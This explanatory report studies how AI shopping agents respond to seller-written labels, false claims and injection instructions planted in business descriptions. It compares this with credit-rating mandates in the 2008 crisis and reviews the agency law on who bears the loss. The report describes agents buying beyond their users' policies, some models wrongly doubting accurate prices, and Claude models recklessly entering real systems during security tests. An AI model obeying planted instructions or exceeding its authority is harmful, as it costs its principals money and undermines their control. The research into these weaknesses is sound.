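A seller can also influence an agent by rewording an accurate listing. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 act for one seller in each category. The model was given the competing listings, the seller's product features and how often the buying agent had chosen each product. It then rewrote the product's title, with instructions not to invent features. The researchers ran 200 trials with the old title and 200 with the new one, using the same shuffled positions for both sets.

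One product was a black desk pad from the brand Aothia. After the brand name, the old title began "Leather Desk Pad Protector", while the new one began "Large PU Leather Desk Pad" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" forward. The word "Large" was new, although the pad was the same size. With the new title, the pad's share of purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer, 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the Gemini result was not statistically significant.

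Most rewrites had a much smaller effect. The product's share did not change significantly in three-quarters of the combinations of category and buying model. The average gain was 2.7 points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. However, each seller in the experiment had only one attempt, whereas a real seller could keep testing titles until one worked.

These agents were free to choose any of the eight products. If an agent were authorised to buy only certain kinds of product, the same wording could affect which products are allowed as well as which are attractive. Both titles call the product a desk pad and a mouse pad, so an agent permitted to buy only desk pads, or only mouse pads, could reasonably accept it.

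### Businesses that describe themselves

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when sellers make false claims. They simulated two markets, one of Mexican restaurants and one of contractors, in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. The larger version of each market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants and reads the description that each one supplied when it registered. It can then ask questions, receive offers and pay for one. The researchers score the purchase as

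utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of what the customer wanted. If the dish costs $11 on average, a suitable restaurant that charges $11 gives a utility of $22 − $11 = $11. A restaurant that also charges $11 but lacks the requested live music gives −$11, because the customer has paid for something that does not meet the request. The researchers report total utility across customers, which combines the effects of unsuitable purchases and overpayment, so it does not measure how often agents went outside the request.

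In the manipulation tests, some businesses added false claims to their descriptions. They invented awards and certificates, claimed to be popular, or raised fears about competitors. Two other versions contained instructions aimed at the customer's agent, which makes them injection attacks rather than labels. The researchers counted how many payments, out of a possible 3.0, went to these businesses.

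| Customer's model | False claims | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Usually under 1.0 payment | Usually under 1.0 payment |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Usually under 1.0 payment | A mean of 1.6 for the stronger version in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments than with honest descriptions | Often all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments, especially after false credentials or popularity claims | Often all payments |
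| Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after false credentials or popularity claims | Often all payments |

The false claims were about reputation and safety, and the researchers do not describe any business falsely claiming a dish or amenity that the customer required. The tests therefore measure which business an agent prefers, not whether it respects a limit set by the customer. However, if a customer had restricted the agent to restaurants with certified organic ingredients, an agent that accepted the false organic certificate used in the study would have treated that restaurant as permitted.

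Agents also did little to compare offers. Depending on the model and market, they accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the third offer 13.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which best resisted false claims, took the first offer every time in some conditions. An agent that accepts the first acceptable offer has little chance to notice that a competitor describes the same service differently.

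Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses in their search results. When the researchers increased the initial results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Experiments that set a limit

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether agents follow simple limits. In each test, they asked the agent for an item such as a fitness watch for no more than $25, a pink stapler or Colgate toothpaste, and only one of the eight products matched. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 made none on budgets or brands but chose the wrong colour 3.8% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5.

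All the labels in these tests were accurate. The tests therefore show that agents can apply a rule to a correct price, colour or brand, but not what an agent would do if a seller described a black stapler as pink.

In another test by the same researchers, some agents doubted information that was correct. The agents chose among eight products that were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. Some models noticed the better option but rejected it, suggesting that the price was a display error or the listing was out of date. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 15.1% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it.

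Shimizu and colleagues found that the sixteen models they tested almost never bought an otherwise suitable product priced 20% above the shopper's stated limit, doing so in 0.4% of cases. Below the limit, price made little difference unless the instructions were cautious. Under the more permissive instructions, models bought in 91% to 99% of cases where the price was below the limit, even when it was 90% of the limit.

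More complicated limits worked less well. The researchers gave the models a short policy summarising each participant's earlier answers, with rules such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and counted how often a model bought automatically when that participant had not allowed it.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
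| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

The policy reduced unauthorised purchases for all sixteen models, but it also made them miss more purchases that the participant would have allowed. Some of the remaining unauthorised purchases may have followed the policy as written, because a few rules cannot capture all of someone's choices.

The models in this test could see the return policy, price and availability as labelled facts, so missing labels do not explain these purchases. A limit enforced outside the model, such as AP2's item list, would apply whatever the model decided.

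### Missing or conflicting evidence

An agent could protect its principal by asking a question when a listing does not support the purchase. Shimizu and colleagues tested agents on pages where reviews disagreed about a feature that mattered to the shopper, such as fit, and on pages with no information about that feature. These situations resemble a conflict between a label and a description, although the researchers did not change the product's category.

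Every model declined to buy in nearly every case when the shopper told it to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, but when told to "just buy the best match", the models declined in about 60% of cases on average, for both fashion and hotels. Under the second instruction, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 models still nearly always declined, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini almost never did. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting.

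Without a personal policy, the models asked for confirmation in 4% of cases, compared with 50% for the human participants. Adding a policy raised the models' rate to 32%.

Another comparison kept the product and its steep discount the same but changed the seller and the explanation. In one version, the regular seller was holding an end-of-season clearance. In the other, a new seller with no ratings gave no reason for the low price. The more cautious models refused the second offer whatever their instructions, while others accepted it more often as the instructions became more permissive.

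Part of the effect came from the seller's lack of ratings. In a follow-up with a normal price, Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought from an unrated seller, and the two Gemini 2.5 models did so about a quarter of the time. The least cautious models still bought at least 93% of the time. A dishonest seller might find it harder to fake a good rating than to label a suspicious discount a clearance.

The researchers also tried having a second, cheaper model check each proposed purchase. It assessed whether the product information resolved the shopper's main concern, and if not, the agent had to ask for confirmation. The check stopped every purchase based on weak evidence, whereas relying on the buying model's own assessment would have stopped only 60% of them. Under the most permissive instructions, the check led to 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agents had asked every time.

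The second model did not have to rely on the first model's judgement, but it still relied on the product information. If a seller falsely wrote that a shoe was wide enough, the second model would probably approve the purchase.

### Letting a model assign the category

A principal could have a model assign the category instead of accepting the supplier's. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this for software tools. Claude Sonnet 5 read each tool's name, description and input format, then classified what the tool could do, such as spend money, send information or delete something. The system then allowed the action, asked the user or blocked it, according to the user's rule for that category.

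On 100 tools that Yan had not used to develop the prompt, the model matched the human reviewers' main category 90% of the time. A tool can do several things and so have several categories, and the model matched the reviewers' full set 69% of the time. Yan deliberately included difficult and high-stakes tools, so the error rate on ordinary tools might be lower.

The human reviewers saw the same supplier-written information as the model and did not run the tools. If a description hid a side effect, the reviewers and the model could agree on the wrong category. Yan did not test descriptions that tried to deceive the classifier. When the model was unsure, the system asked the user, but it could still apply the wrong rule if the model was confident and wrong.

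Yan's second experiment measured how people supervise an agent. The agent followed a script, and Yan had already checked the categories of its actions. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action individually, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four categories.

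The group using category rules had the weakest protection, blocking 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points fewer than the automated reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Accurate categories and a request for confirmation may therefore not prevent excessive actions if people approve them when asked.

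### When the principal's side supplies the wrong description

A label from the people an agent works for can also mislead it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

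"Simulated" acted as a label here, because some actions were acceptable in a simulation but not on other people's systems. The label came from the agents' own principal rather than a counterparty, and it could be wrong without anyone lying. These cases show that a model can keep acting on a label despite evidence against it, but the same models might not accept a false product category from a seller, because agents have more reason to trust their own principal's description.

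### Applying the results to real purchases

In the simulated shop, agents could not open a product page or read individual reviews. A real shopping agent might find details there that contradict the seller's title, or more misleading claims. The Magentic markets did not let agents learn from earlier purchases, so a restaurant with false credentials could not lose customers by gaining a bad reputation.

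To check whether their short product summaries had made the task unrealistic, Shimizu and colleagues put the same information into long, web-style pages and retested five models. The gap in purchase rates between good and weak evidence fell from 65 to 57 percentage points, so most of the effect remained.

Nobody lost money in these shopping experiments. Real losses would give companies a reason to add checks and sellers a reason to look for claims that get past those checks. An agent might also take more risks if it recognised that the shop was artificial. The experiments with tags and titles did not test for this.

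While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release. The preview slightly favoured products in the bottom row, but the release favoured the top row. With the same products on offer, one Fitbit watch's share fell by 25.1 percentage points. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same results in August and late September 2025. A company could therefore rely on a test for a while if it kept the same model, but would need to repeat it after an upgrade.

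Researchers could easily run the missing experiment on category limits in such a shop. They could tell an agent to buy only office supplies and show it the $900 software subscription. The supplier would list it under software in half the trials and under office supplies in the other half, with the same title, description and price. The difference in purchase rates would measure how much the supplier's label widened the range of purchases the agent treated as authorised. With 200 trials of each version, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than ten percentage points.

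## Investment mandates written in credit ratings

The bond markets of the 2000s offer a close substitute for the missing experiment on category limits, although people rather than AI agents managed the money. Pension funds and other investors had limited their managers to bonds with high credit ratings. Banks then created new kinds of security, paid rating agencies to assess them, and sold them to those managers. This precedent has the longest record of outcomes of them all, but it applies to software only by analogy.

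### A rating as the limit of a manager's authority

A credit rating is an agency's assessment of how likely a borrower is to repay. On the scale used by Standard & Poor's (S&P), ratings run from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to BB and below. Bonds rated BBB or better are "investment grade", and the rest are "junk". The three dominant agencies are Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

A pension fund's trustees cannot approve every bond their manager buys, so they set limits such as "investment grade only". According to the ECGI article *The Private Use of Credit Ratings*, this private use of ratings predates their use in regulation and remains more widespread. In the earlier notation, A is {AAA, AA, A, BBB} and l(x) is the rating an agency has given to bond x.

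Governments also wrote ratings into law. *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report on the 2008 crisis, gives several examples. Money market funds could buy only securities with one of the two highest short-term ratings, or comparable unrated ones. The Department of Labor restricted pension funds to securities rated A or higher. Banks could buy BBB securities but had to hold five times as much capital against them as against AAA or AA ones.

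The rating agencies defined the categories and assigned the ratings, the manager checked each rating against the mandate, and the fund bore the loss if the rating was wrong. The issuer, usually a bank for mortgage securities, paid for the rating. Unlike the office's supplier, the issuer could not write its own label, but it chose which agencies to hire and could take its next deal elsewhere. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, argues that the legal rules added to the pressure on agencies, because many regulated institutions could not buy products with lower ratings.

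### How a pool of mortgages became mostly triple-A

To create a mortgage-backed security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. It divides these claims into slices called *tranches*. Investors in the top tranche are paid first, and those in the bottom tranche take the first losses.

Suppose a pool of $100 million has a bottom tranche of $1 million, a middle tranche of $21 million and a top tranche of $78 million. If the pool loses L, a tranche of size s with lower tranches totalling a beneath it loses

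min(s, max(0, L − a))

The top tranche therefore loses nothing until the pool has lost $22 million. An agency that considers such a loss extremely unlikely can rate the top tranche triple-A, even if many of the borrowers have poor credit.

These proportions come from a security the Commission traced, which Citigroup created in 2006 from loans made by New Century, a subprime lender (one that lends to people with weak credit). By value, 78% of it was triple-A, 21% was in the middle tranches and 1% was at the bottom.

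The middle tranches were harder to sell. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* explains how banks solved this with *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs), which bought middle tranches from many deals, pooled them and divided the pool into new tranches. The rating agencies rated most of the new tranches triple-A because they accepted the banks' argument that if one underlying security failed, a second was unlikely to fail at the same time.

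Suppose a CDO buys $100 million of middle tranches from many pools like the one above, and its own top tranche is $80 million. If one pool in five loses 10% and the others lose at most 1%, the CDO loses about $8.6 million, and its top tranche loses nothing. The table shows what happens if all the pools lose the same share.

| Loss on every pool | Loss on the middle tranche | Loss on the pool's triple-A tranche | Loss on the CDO's triple-A tranche |
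|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 43% | 0% | 29% |
| 15% | 67% | 0% | 58% |
| 22% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

When every pool loses 22%, one triple-A tranche is intact and the other is worthless, yet a mandate that allowed triple-A securities would have allowed both. Actual losses were closer to those in the table than to the scattered losses the agencies had assumed, because subprime borrowers across the country defaulted in large numbers at the same time.

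### New products under old instructions

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, said at a hearing that Moody's had rated 42,625 of the mortgage securities triple-A (HuffPost, *FCIC Testimony*). In early 2010, only six private-sector companies in the United States had that rating. A client could have written "triple-A only" into a mandate with a few very strong borrowers in mind, and the same words would have authorised the purchase of tens of thousands of mortgage securities.

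In the office example, E grew when the supplier moved an existing product to another heading. In the bond market, E could grow even if every existing bond kept its rating. If X is the set of securities on sale, then

E = {x ∈ X : l(x) ∈ A}

Banks added new securities to X and designed them to receive ratings in A.

Two triple-A tranches of the Citigroup deal paid 0.04 and 0.24 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, a difference of $200,000 a year on $100 million. Some of the extra interest probably compensated investors for waiting longer to be repaid. Still, a manager who is judged on returns and limited only by ratings will tend to prefer the highest-paying securities with an acceptable rating, and these may also be the riskiest.

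A pension fund could also be exposed to New Century's loans through two layers of investment, each with its own rating. One buyer of the Citigroup deal's AA+ tranche was Cheyne Finance, a *structured investment vehicle*, which borrowed money from investors to buy highly rated securities. Cheyne itself was rated triple-A, and one of its investors was CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees.

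### The downgrades and the Commission's explanation

The Angelides Commission found that Moody's rated $869 billion of mortgage securities triple-A in 2006 and eventually downgraded 83% of them. It also found that by April 2010 Moody's had cut 73% of the 2006 triple-A securities to junk, so even a mandate that required only an "investment grade" rating no longer allowed them.

A downgrade can take a bond out of E after the manager has bought it. If the mandate also limits what the manager may hold, the manager may have to sell at the same time as others with similar mandates. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the mass downgrades triggered the collapse of the market for these securities. According to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, S&P replied that its downgrades reflected the deterioration rather than causing it.

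The Commission used Moody's as a case study and found several weaknesses in its models:

- The models relied partly on data from periods when borrowers had repaid well.
- They simulated many economic scenarios, but house prices rose on average across them, and the models gave little weight to a sharp national fall.
- Moody's had no model designed for subprime deals until late 2006, after it had rated thousands of subprime securities.
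- Moody's used information about each loan from the issuer and did not review individual loans itself.

Because of the last weakness, the seller influenced the label even though an outside agency assigned it. If a lender recorded a borrower's income wrongly, Moody's had no procedure for catching the error.

Moody's also drew on precedent when it rated the Citigroup deal. Its lead analyst noted that the deal resembled an earlier one with New Century loans and recommended the same level of protection against losses. Moody's then adjusted that level for some of the riskier loans. It downgraded three of the deal's tranches within a year of issue and eventually downgraded all of them.

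In its conclusions, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and resources despite record profits, and a lack of public oversight. Gary Witt, a former Moody's manager, told the Commission that banks routinely threatened to take their business to a competitor. According to a press statement from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products such as these.

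### Replies to the criticism

Moody's standard disclaimer describes ratings as "statements of opinion and not statements of fact". US courts had accepted a version of this argument and treated ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment, so the agencies were not liable for misstatements in securities registrations. Witt told the Commission that people expected too much of ratings and that an investment decision should rest on much more than a rating.

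This is a fair objection to any mandate that treats a rating as sufficient, since the agencies did not write the mandates. But they knew how clients used the ratings, earned more because of it, and presented the ratings as objective. Legal Newsline reports that Moody's agreed to pay $863.8 million to the US Justice Department and a group of states over allegations that it had misled the public about the ratings' objectivity.

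Moody's also denied that it had ignored the danger. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, a statement to the Senate, its chief executive listed warnings Moody's had published about subprime loans. He said that between 2003 and 2006 it had steadily raised its loss estimates and required more protection for each rating. The later downgrades suggest these changes were far too small.

Some investors understood the limits of ratings. Arnold Cattani, the chairman of a small California bank, asked his finance chief what would happen to the bank's mortgage securities if a borrower in Iowa defaulted. The finance chief couldn't answer, so Cattani told him to sell them all. A program that compares ratings with a list would not check how a default would affect the securities unless somebody had written that check into it.

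Other investors could not easily have done better. The Commission found that some pension funds and university endowments had neither the agencies' data nor the skills to analyse the securities, and Jerome Fons, a former Moody's managing director, said investors generally could not get data on individual loans. Even professionals relied on the ratings. Wing Chau, a CDO manager, told the Commission that their stability had "lulled" many investors, including himself.

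People also disagree about how much of the error came from issuers paying for ratings. CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers shopped for the most generous agency. But Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept many of the top CDO tranches they created and suffered some of the largest losses. If they had known the ratings were inflated, they would have had good reason to sell those tranches. The Commission says these firms believed their own models. Being paid by issuers probably made the agencies less willing to question a model that produced high ratings, but changing who paid would not have corrected the shared belief that house prices would not fall everywhere at once.

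The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig question whether the ratings were as wrong as the downgrades imply. They studied US mortgage securities issued up to 2008 without government backing. Total losses through 2013 were under $350 billion, or about 6.5% of the securities' market value before the crisis, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*. Triple-A securities lost 2.3% on average, and subprime triple-A securities did particularly well.

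These findings are compatible with heavy losses on CDOs, which Ospina and Uhlig's figures do not cover. In the example above, a 15% loss on every pool causes no loss on the original triple-A tranche but reduces the value of the CDO's triple-A tranche by 58%. Many of the original ratings may therefore have been roughly right about eventual losses, while the same rating on a CDO was badly wrong. An investor who had to sell after a downgrade could also have lost much more than one who waited until 2013.

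Ratings are harder to check than the labels in the earlier cases because they are forecasts. An auditor can open a box to see whether it contains toner, but one default does not prove a triple-A rating wrong, since even an accurate one allows for a small chance of default. Clients would have to compare many ratings with several years of results, and a new type of product has no such record when managers start buying it.

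### The CalPERS suits

CalPERS invested $1.3 billion in Cheyne and two similar vehicles, Stanfield Victoria and Sigma, in 2006. All three had triple-A ratings but collapsed. In July 2009, CalPERS sued Moody's, S&P and Fitch in a California court for "negligent misrepresentations", according to *Calpers lawsuit tests ratings agency liability in defaults*. CalPERS estimated its losses at as much as $1 billion.

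Law360's *CalPERS Reaches Deal With Fitch In False Ratings Suit* reports a settlement with Fitch but not its terms. S&P settled with CalPERS for $125 million in February 2015, and Moody's for $130 million in March 2016. The total of $255 million, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *CalPERS settles with Moody's for $130 million in ratings case* (2016), is about a quarter of the highest estimate of the loss. CalPERS was also due $176 million from California's share of a separate settlement between S&P and the Justice Department, according to Orrick's *California Public Employees' Retirement System Settles with Credit Rating Agency* (2015).

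During CalPERS's lawsuit, a California appeals court ruled that rating agencies could be liable for negligent misrepresentation in their ratings of privately placed securities, which issuers sell to selected investors instead of the public. PLANSPONSOR's *CalPERS Secures $130 Million in Settlement from Moody's* reports that CalPERS calls its settlements the largest known recoveries from Moody's and S&P in a private suit for damages. Many other investors recovered nothing. By Moody's count, investors and others had filed almost 60 suits over its ratings since 2007, and BenefitsPRO (2016) reports that 21 of the international suits had been dismissed or withdrawn.

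### Removing ratings from federal rules

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation. Section 939A gave every federal agency a year to find where its regulations relied on credit ratings. Each agency then had to replace those references with its own standard of creditworthiness, according to UNSW's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings*.

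A companion provision, section 939, did the same for several statutes. One banking law had restricted bonds that were "not of investment grade". The replacement wording, shown in University of Cincinnati's *Removal of Statutory References to Credit Ratings*, covers any bond that does not meet creditworthiness standards set by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator.

The agencies took years to finish removing references to credit ratings from their regulations. The Federal Reserve published its review in July 2011, and the Securities and Exchange Commission published new rules for brokers in January 2014 (SEC, 2014). ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC to Remove References to Credit Ratings from International Banking Regulations* (2018) reports that the FDIC was still removing references in February 2018.

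OCC's *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings* (2012), a rule from the regulator of national banks, now requires a bank to judge for itself whether an issuer has adequate capacity to repay. The bank may still consult ratings but can no longer rely on them alone. This stops a seller from getting a security into the permitted category simply by paying a rating agency. However, the bank now does the classifying, and a bank that wants a higher return has a reason to be lenient. Government examiners can challenge the bank's judgement, but a pension fund with a small staff may have nobody who can challenge its investment manager's.

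Section 939A did not apply to private mandates, and their use of ratings grew. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* (Baghai, Becker and Pitschner, 2022) analysed the text of fund mandates and found that 94% of US bond funds and 65% of European ones used ratings in some way by 2020. The share not using them had fallen by almost half in both places since 2010, which implies a drop from about 11% to 6% in the United States.

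Baghai and colleagues attribute this to a lack of practical alternatives. Clients need a limit they can write in a sentence and check easily, and a crisis gives them more reason to restrict their managers, even if the available measure is flawed. The study measures whether mandates mention ratings, so it does not show how many rely on them alone. A mandate could, for example, allow only triple-A securities and also require the client's approval for any type of product that did not exist when the client signed it. Such a clause could have made a manager ask the client before buying a CDO for the first time. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a new type, and a bank selling CDOs could describe them as ordinary bonds.

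## Who bears the loss when a label was wrong

The loss from a wrong label falls first on whoever paid, and stays there unless the law of agency, contract or payments shifts it to someone else. CalPERS needed more than six years of litigation to recover part of its losses on securities rated triple-A, and an office that unintentionally bought a $900 subscription is unlikely to sue at all. Courts and legislatures developed most of these rules for human agents or simpler software, so applying them to an AI agent that relied on a seller's label requires much inference. The law below is American unless stated otherwise.

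### Authority starts with the principal

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) is a summary of case law that US courts often follow. It describes two kinds of authority that let an agent commit its principal to a contract:

- *Actual authority* exists when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to take the action.
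- *Apparent authority* exists when the other party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief is traceable to something the principal communicated.

Both tests depend on the principal's words or conduct. When a supplier lists a subscription under "office supplies", that is the supplier's conduct, not the office's, so the heading by itself gives the agent no authority. If a manager tells a human assistant to buy only paper and toner, a catalogue heading does not widen that instruction.

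A supplier's heading can still be evidence of what the assistant may buy. An assistant told to "reorder ordinary office supplies" has to work out which products qualify, and the heading may make it more reasonable to believe that a particular product does. It would support buying an unfamiliar brand of stapler much better than buying a $900 subscription that renews every year.

Apparent authority also depends on what the supplier knows. The supplier may see only an order from the office's account and a valid card. FBT Gibbons points out that a merchant often cannot see the principal's instructions, so its belief that the agent is authorised may rest on signals the agent's platform chose to send. A signed AP2 mandate would give the supplier a stronger basis for that belief, since it records limits the user approved.

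### How the office can become bound anyway

An office can adopt the supplier's categories as its own. If the manager tells the agent to buy anything this supplier lists under office supplies, the agent will usually have actual authority to buy whatever appears under that heading. But the agent must still reasonably believe that the manager wants the purchase, and it could not reasonably believe that about a $20,000 boat listed there.

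The office can also become liable for the price by keeping the goods. Under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which governs sales of goods in most of the United States, a buyer who fails to reject goods after a reasonable chance to inspect them has accepted them and owes the price. The buyer can still claim damages if the goods did not match the contract, but must notify the seller within a reasonable time. An office that leaves a laptop unopened in a cupboard for six months may therefore have to pay for it.

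The third route is *ratification*, in which a principal approves an unauthorised act after the fact. It can do so expressly or through conduct, such as using the subscription after learning how the agent bought it. Three limits on ratification are important here:

- The principal generally has to know the material facts. A bookkeeper who pays an invoice marked "office supplies", unaware that it is for software, has probably not ratified the purchase.
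- Ratification covers the whole transaction. The office cannot keep the software and reject the renewal terms.
- A seller cannot benefit from a ratification that it obtained by misrepresentation.

If the office knowingly pays for three subscriptions that its agent found listed under office supplies, both the agent and the supplier have better grounds to believe that a fourth is acceptable.

### Adapting the rules to software

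In law, an agent must be a person or an organisation. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so an AI agent cannot hold authority in the strict sense.

Lawyers can deal with this in several ways. One is to treat the program as a tool, which makes its order the office's own order. Authority then largely stops being an issue, and the office has to rely on misrepresentation or mistake to escape the contract. Another is to apply agency law by analogy and ask whether a reasonable human in the program's position would have believed that the purchase was authorised. This gives the office more protection, because an order that exceeds the instruction may not bind it.

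The analogy with human agents is weakest on whether the agent inferred its authority reasonably. FBT Gibbons explains that a court can judge a human agent's inference against industry practice and a shared commercial context. An AI system may infer authority from a ranking model or a substitution rule, which is harder to connect to anything the principal communicated.

A court could also treat the company that provides the AI agent as the legal agent, since a company can owe duties and pay damages. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's analysis, identifies disputes between users and these companies as the main unsettled risk. Statutes do not resolve these disputes, so courts must examine what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

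### Three disputes over the same subscription

Suppose the agent buys the $900 subscription and the manager objects as soon as the invoice arrives. The outcome depends on why the subscription was classified as office supplies. The table gives the most likely result for each reason under ordinary US contract law, though a court could decide any of them differently.

| | Knowingly false label | Honest label, different taxonomy | Vague instruction |
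|---|---|---|---|
| **Why it was listed there** | The supplier's own definition excludes software, but it knows that agents buy from this heading | The supplier's definition includes software and the office's does not | Both definitions include software, but the manager meant paper and toner |
| **Authority** | The supplier cannot claim apparent authority if it knew that the purchase was outside the agent's limits | Depends on whether the office gave the agent its own definition | Depends on what the agent could reasonably infer |
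| **Misrepresentation** | Strong claim | Possible if the heading would mislead a reasonable buyer | None |
| **Mistake** | Available, but adds little | Usually fails unless the supplier had reason to know | Usually fails |
| **Likely to bear the loss** | Supplier | Office, unless it sent its definition | Office, or the agent's provider |

Even if the label was false, the agent may well have had actual authority, because a reasonable buyer could have believed the heading. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the office can still cancel the contract if it justifiably relied on a misrepresentation that was either fraudulent or material. If the misrepresentation was intentional, the office may also be entitled to damages.

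The supplier would reply that the page title plainly said "software subscription", so nobody was misled. This answer is weak because the supplier chose the category heading to attract automated orders, and because contract law tolerates some carelessness in the victim of a misrepresentation. The office would still have to show that the heading led to the purchase. A log recording that the agent filtered the catalogue by category would help a great deal to prove this.

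It may be harder to prove what the supplier knew if software chose the heading. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The exchange had reversed the trades and argued that the firm that profited knew they were a mistake. Most of the judges looked at what the firm's programmer knew and believed between writing the program and the trades, and ruled against the exchange. A supplier could similarly argue that its catalogue software had learned to list subscriptions under office supplies because they sold better there, and that no employee had decided to mislead anyone. That would weaken a fraud claim, but in the United States the office could still try to cancel the contract on the ground that the heading was a material misrepresentation, which does not require intent.

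If the office gave its agent the Michigan guide, which puts software under a separate heading, the agent lacked actual authority. But the office also presented the agent to the supplier as its buyer, so the supplier has a good argument that the agent had apparent authority.

The law of mistake gives the office little help. If just one party was mistaken, it can usually cancel the contract only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The mistaken party also bears the risk if it knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway. A supplier could argue that an office does this whenever it tells an agent to buy by category without first reading the category's definition.

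In *Frigaliment*, the frozen chicken case, the disputed word was in the contract. Here both sides agreed on a one-year subscription for $900, but the disputed words, "office supplies", were in a mandate that the supplier may never have seen. If the office's agent had sent its definition with the order, the supplier would have had reason to know that the subscription did not qualify. Besides catching errors, a record of the kind suggested for the hotel booking could therefore move the loss to the supplier.

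When an office manager gives an agent a vague instruction, and nobody has misled the office, the only mistake is the manager's, and the dispute is over what the instruction authorised. FBT Gibbons describes a user who asks an agent to reorder "the usual" toner. The usual cartridge is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The platform can show that the agent followed its substitution rule and stayed under the spending limit, but this does not prove that the user authorised a new seller or the extra charge.

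Goodwin describes a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but allows only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. An office could similarly argue that "ordinary" implied something it had bought before. This argument seems stronger against the agent's provider, which designed the system that interpreted the instruction, than against a supplier that received a normal order.

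### Laws on automated contracts

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under this law, two programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms, so the lack of human review is not a defence by itself. According to the official commentary, a program is its user's tool, and the user is generally responsible for the result.

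UETA also lets a person undo some errors made while dealing with a seller's program. The program must have given the person no chance to prevent or correct the error, and the person must notify the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 at a checkout with no confirmation page might qualify. The rule covers errors the individual makes, so it probably does not apply when the buyer's own AI agent places the order. In that case, the ordinary law of mistake would apply.

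The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has legal force only where a legislature enacts it. The Model Law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This attribution holds even if the result is unexpected.

An optional provision comes closer to the problem of labels. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

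1. The system's user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

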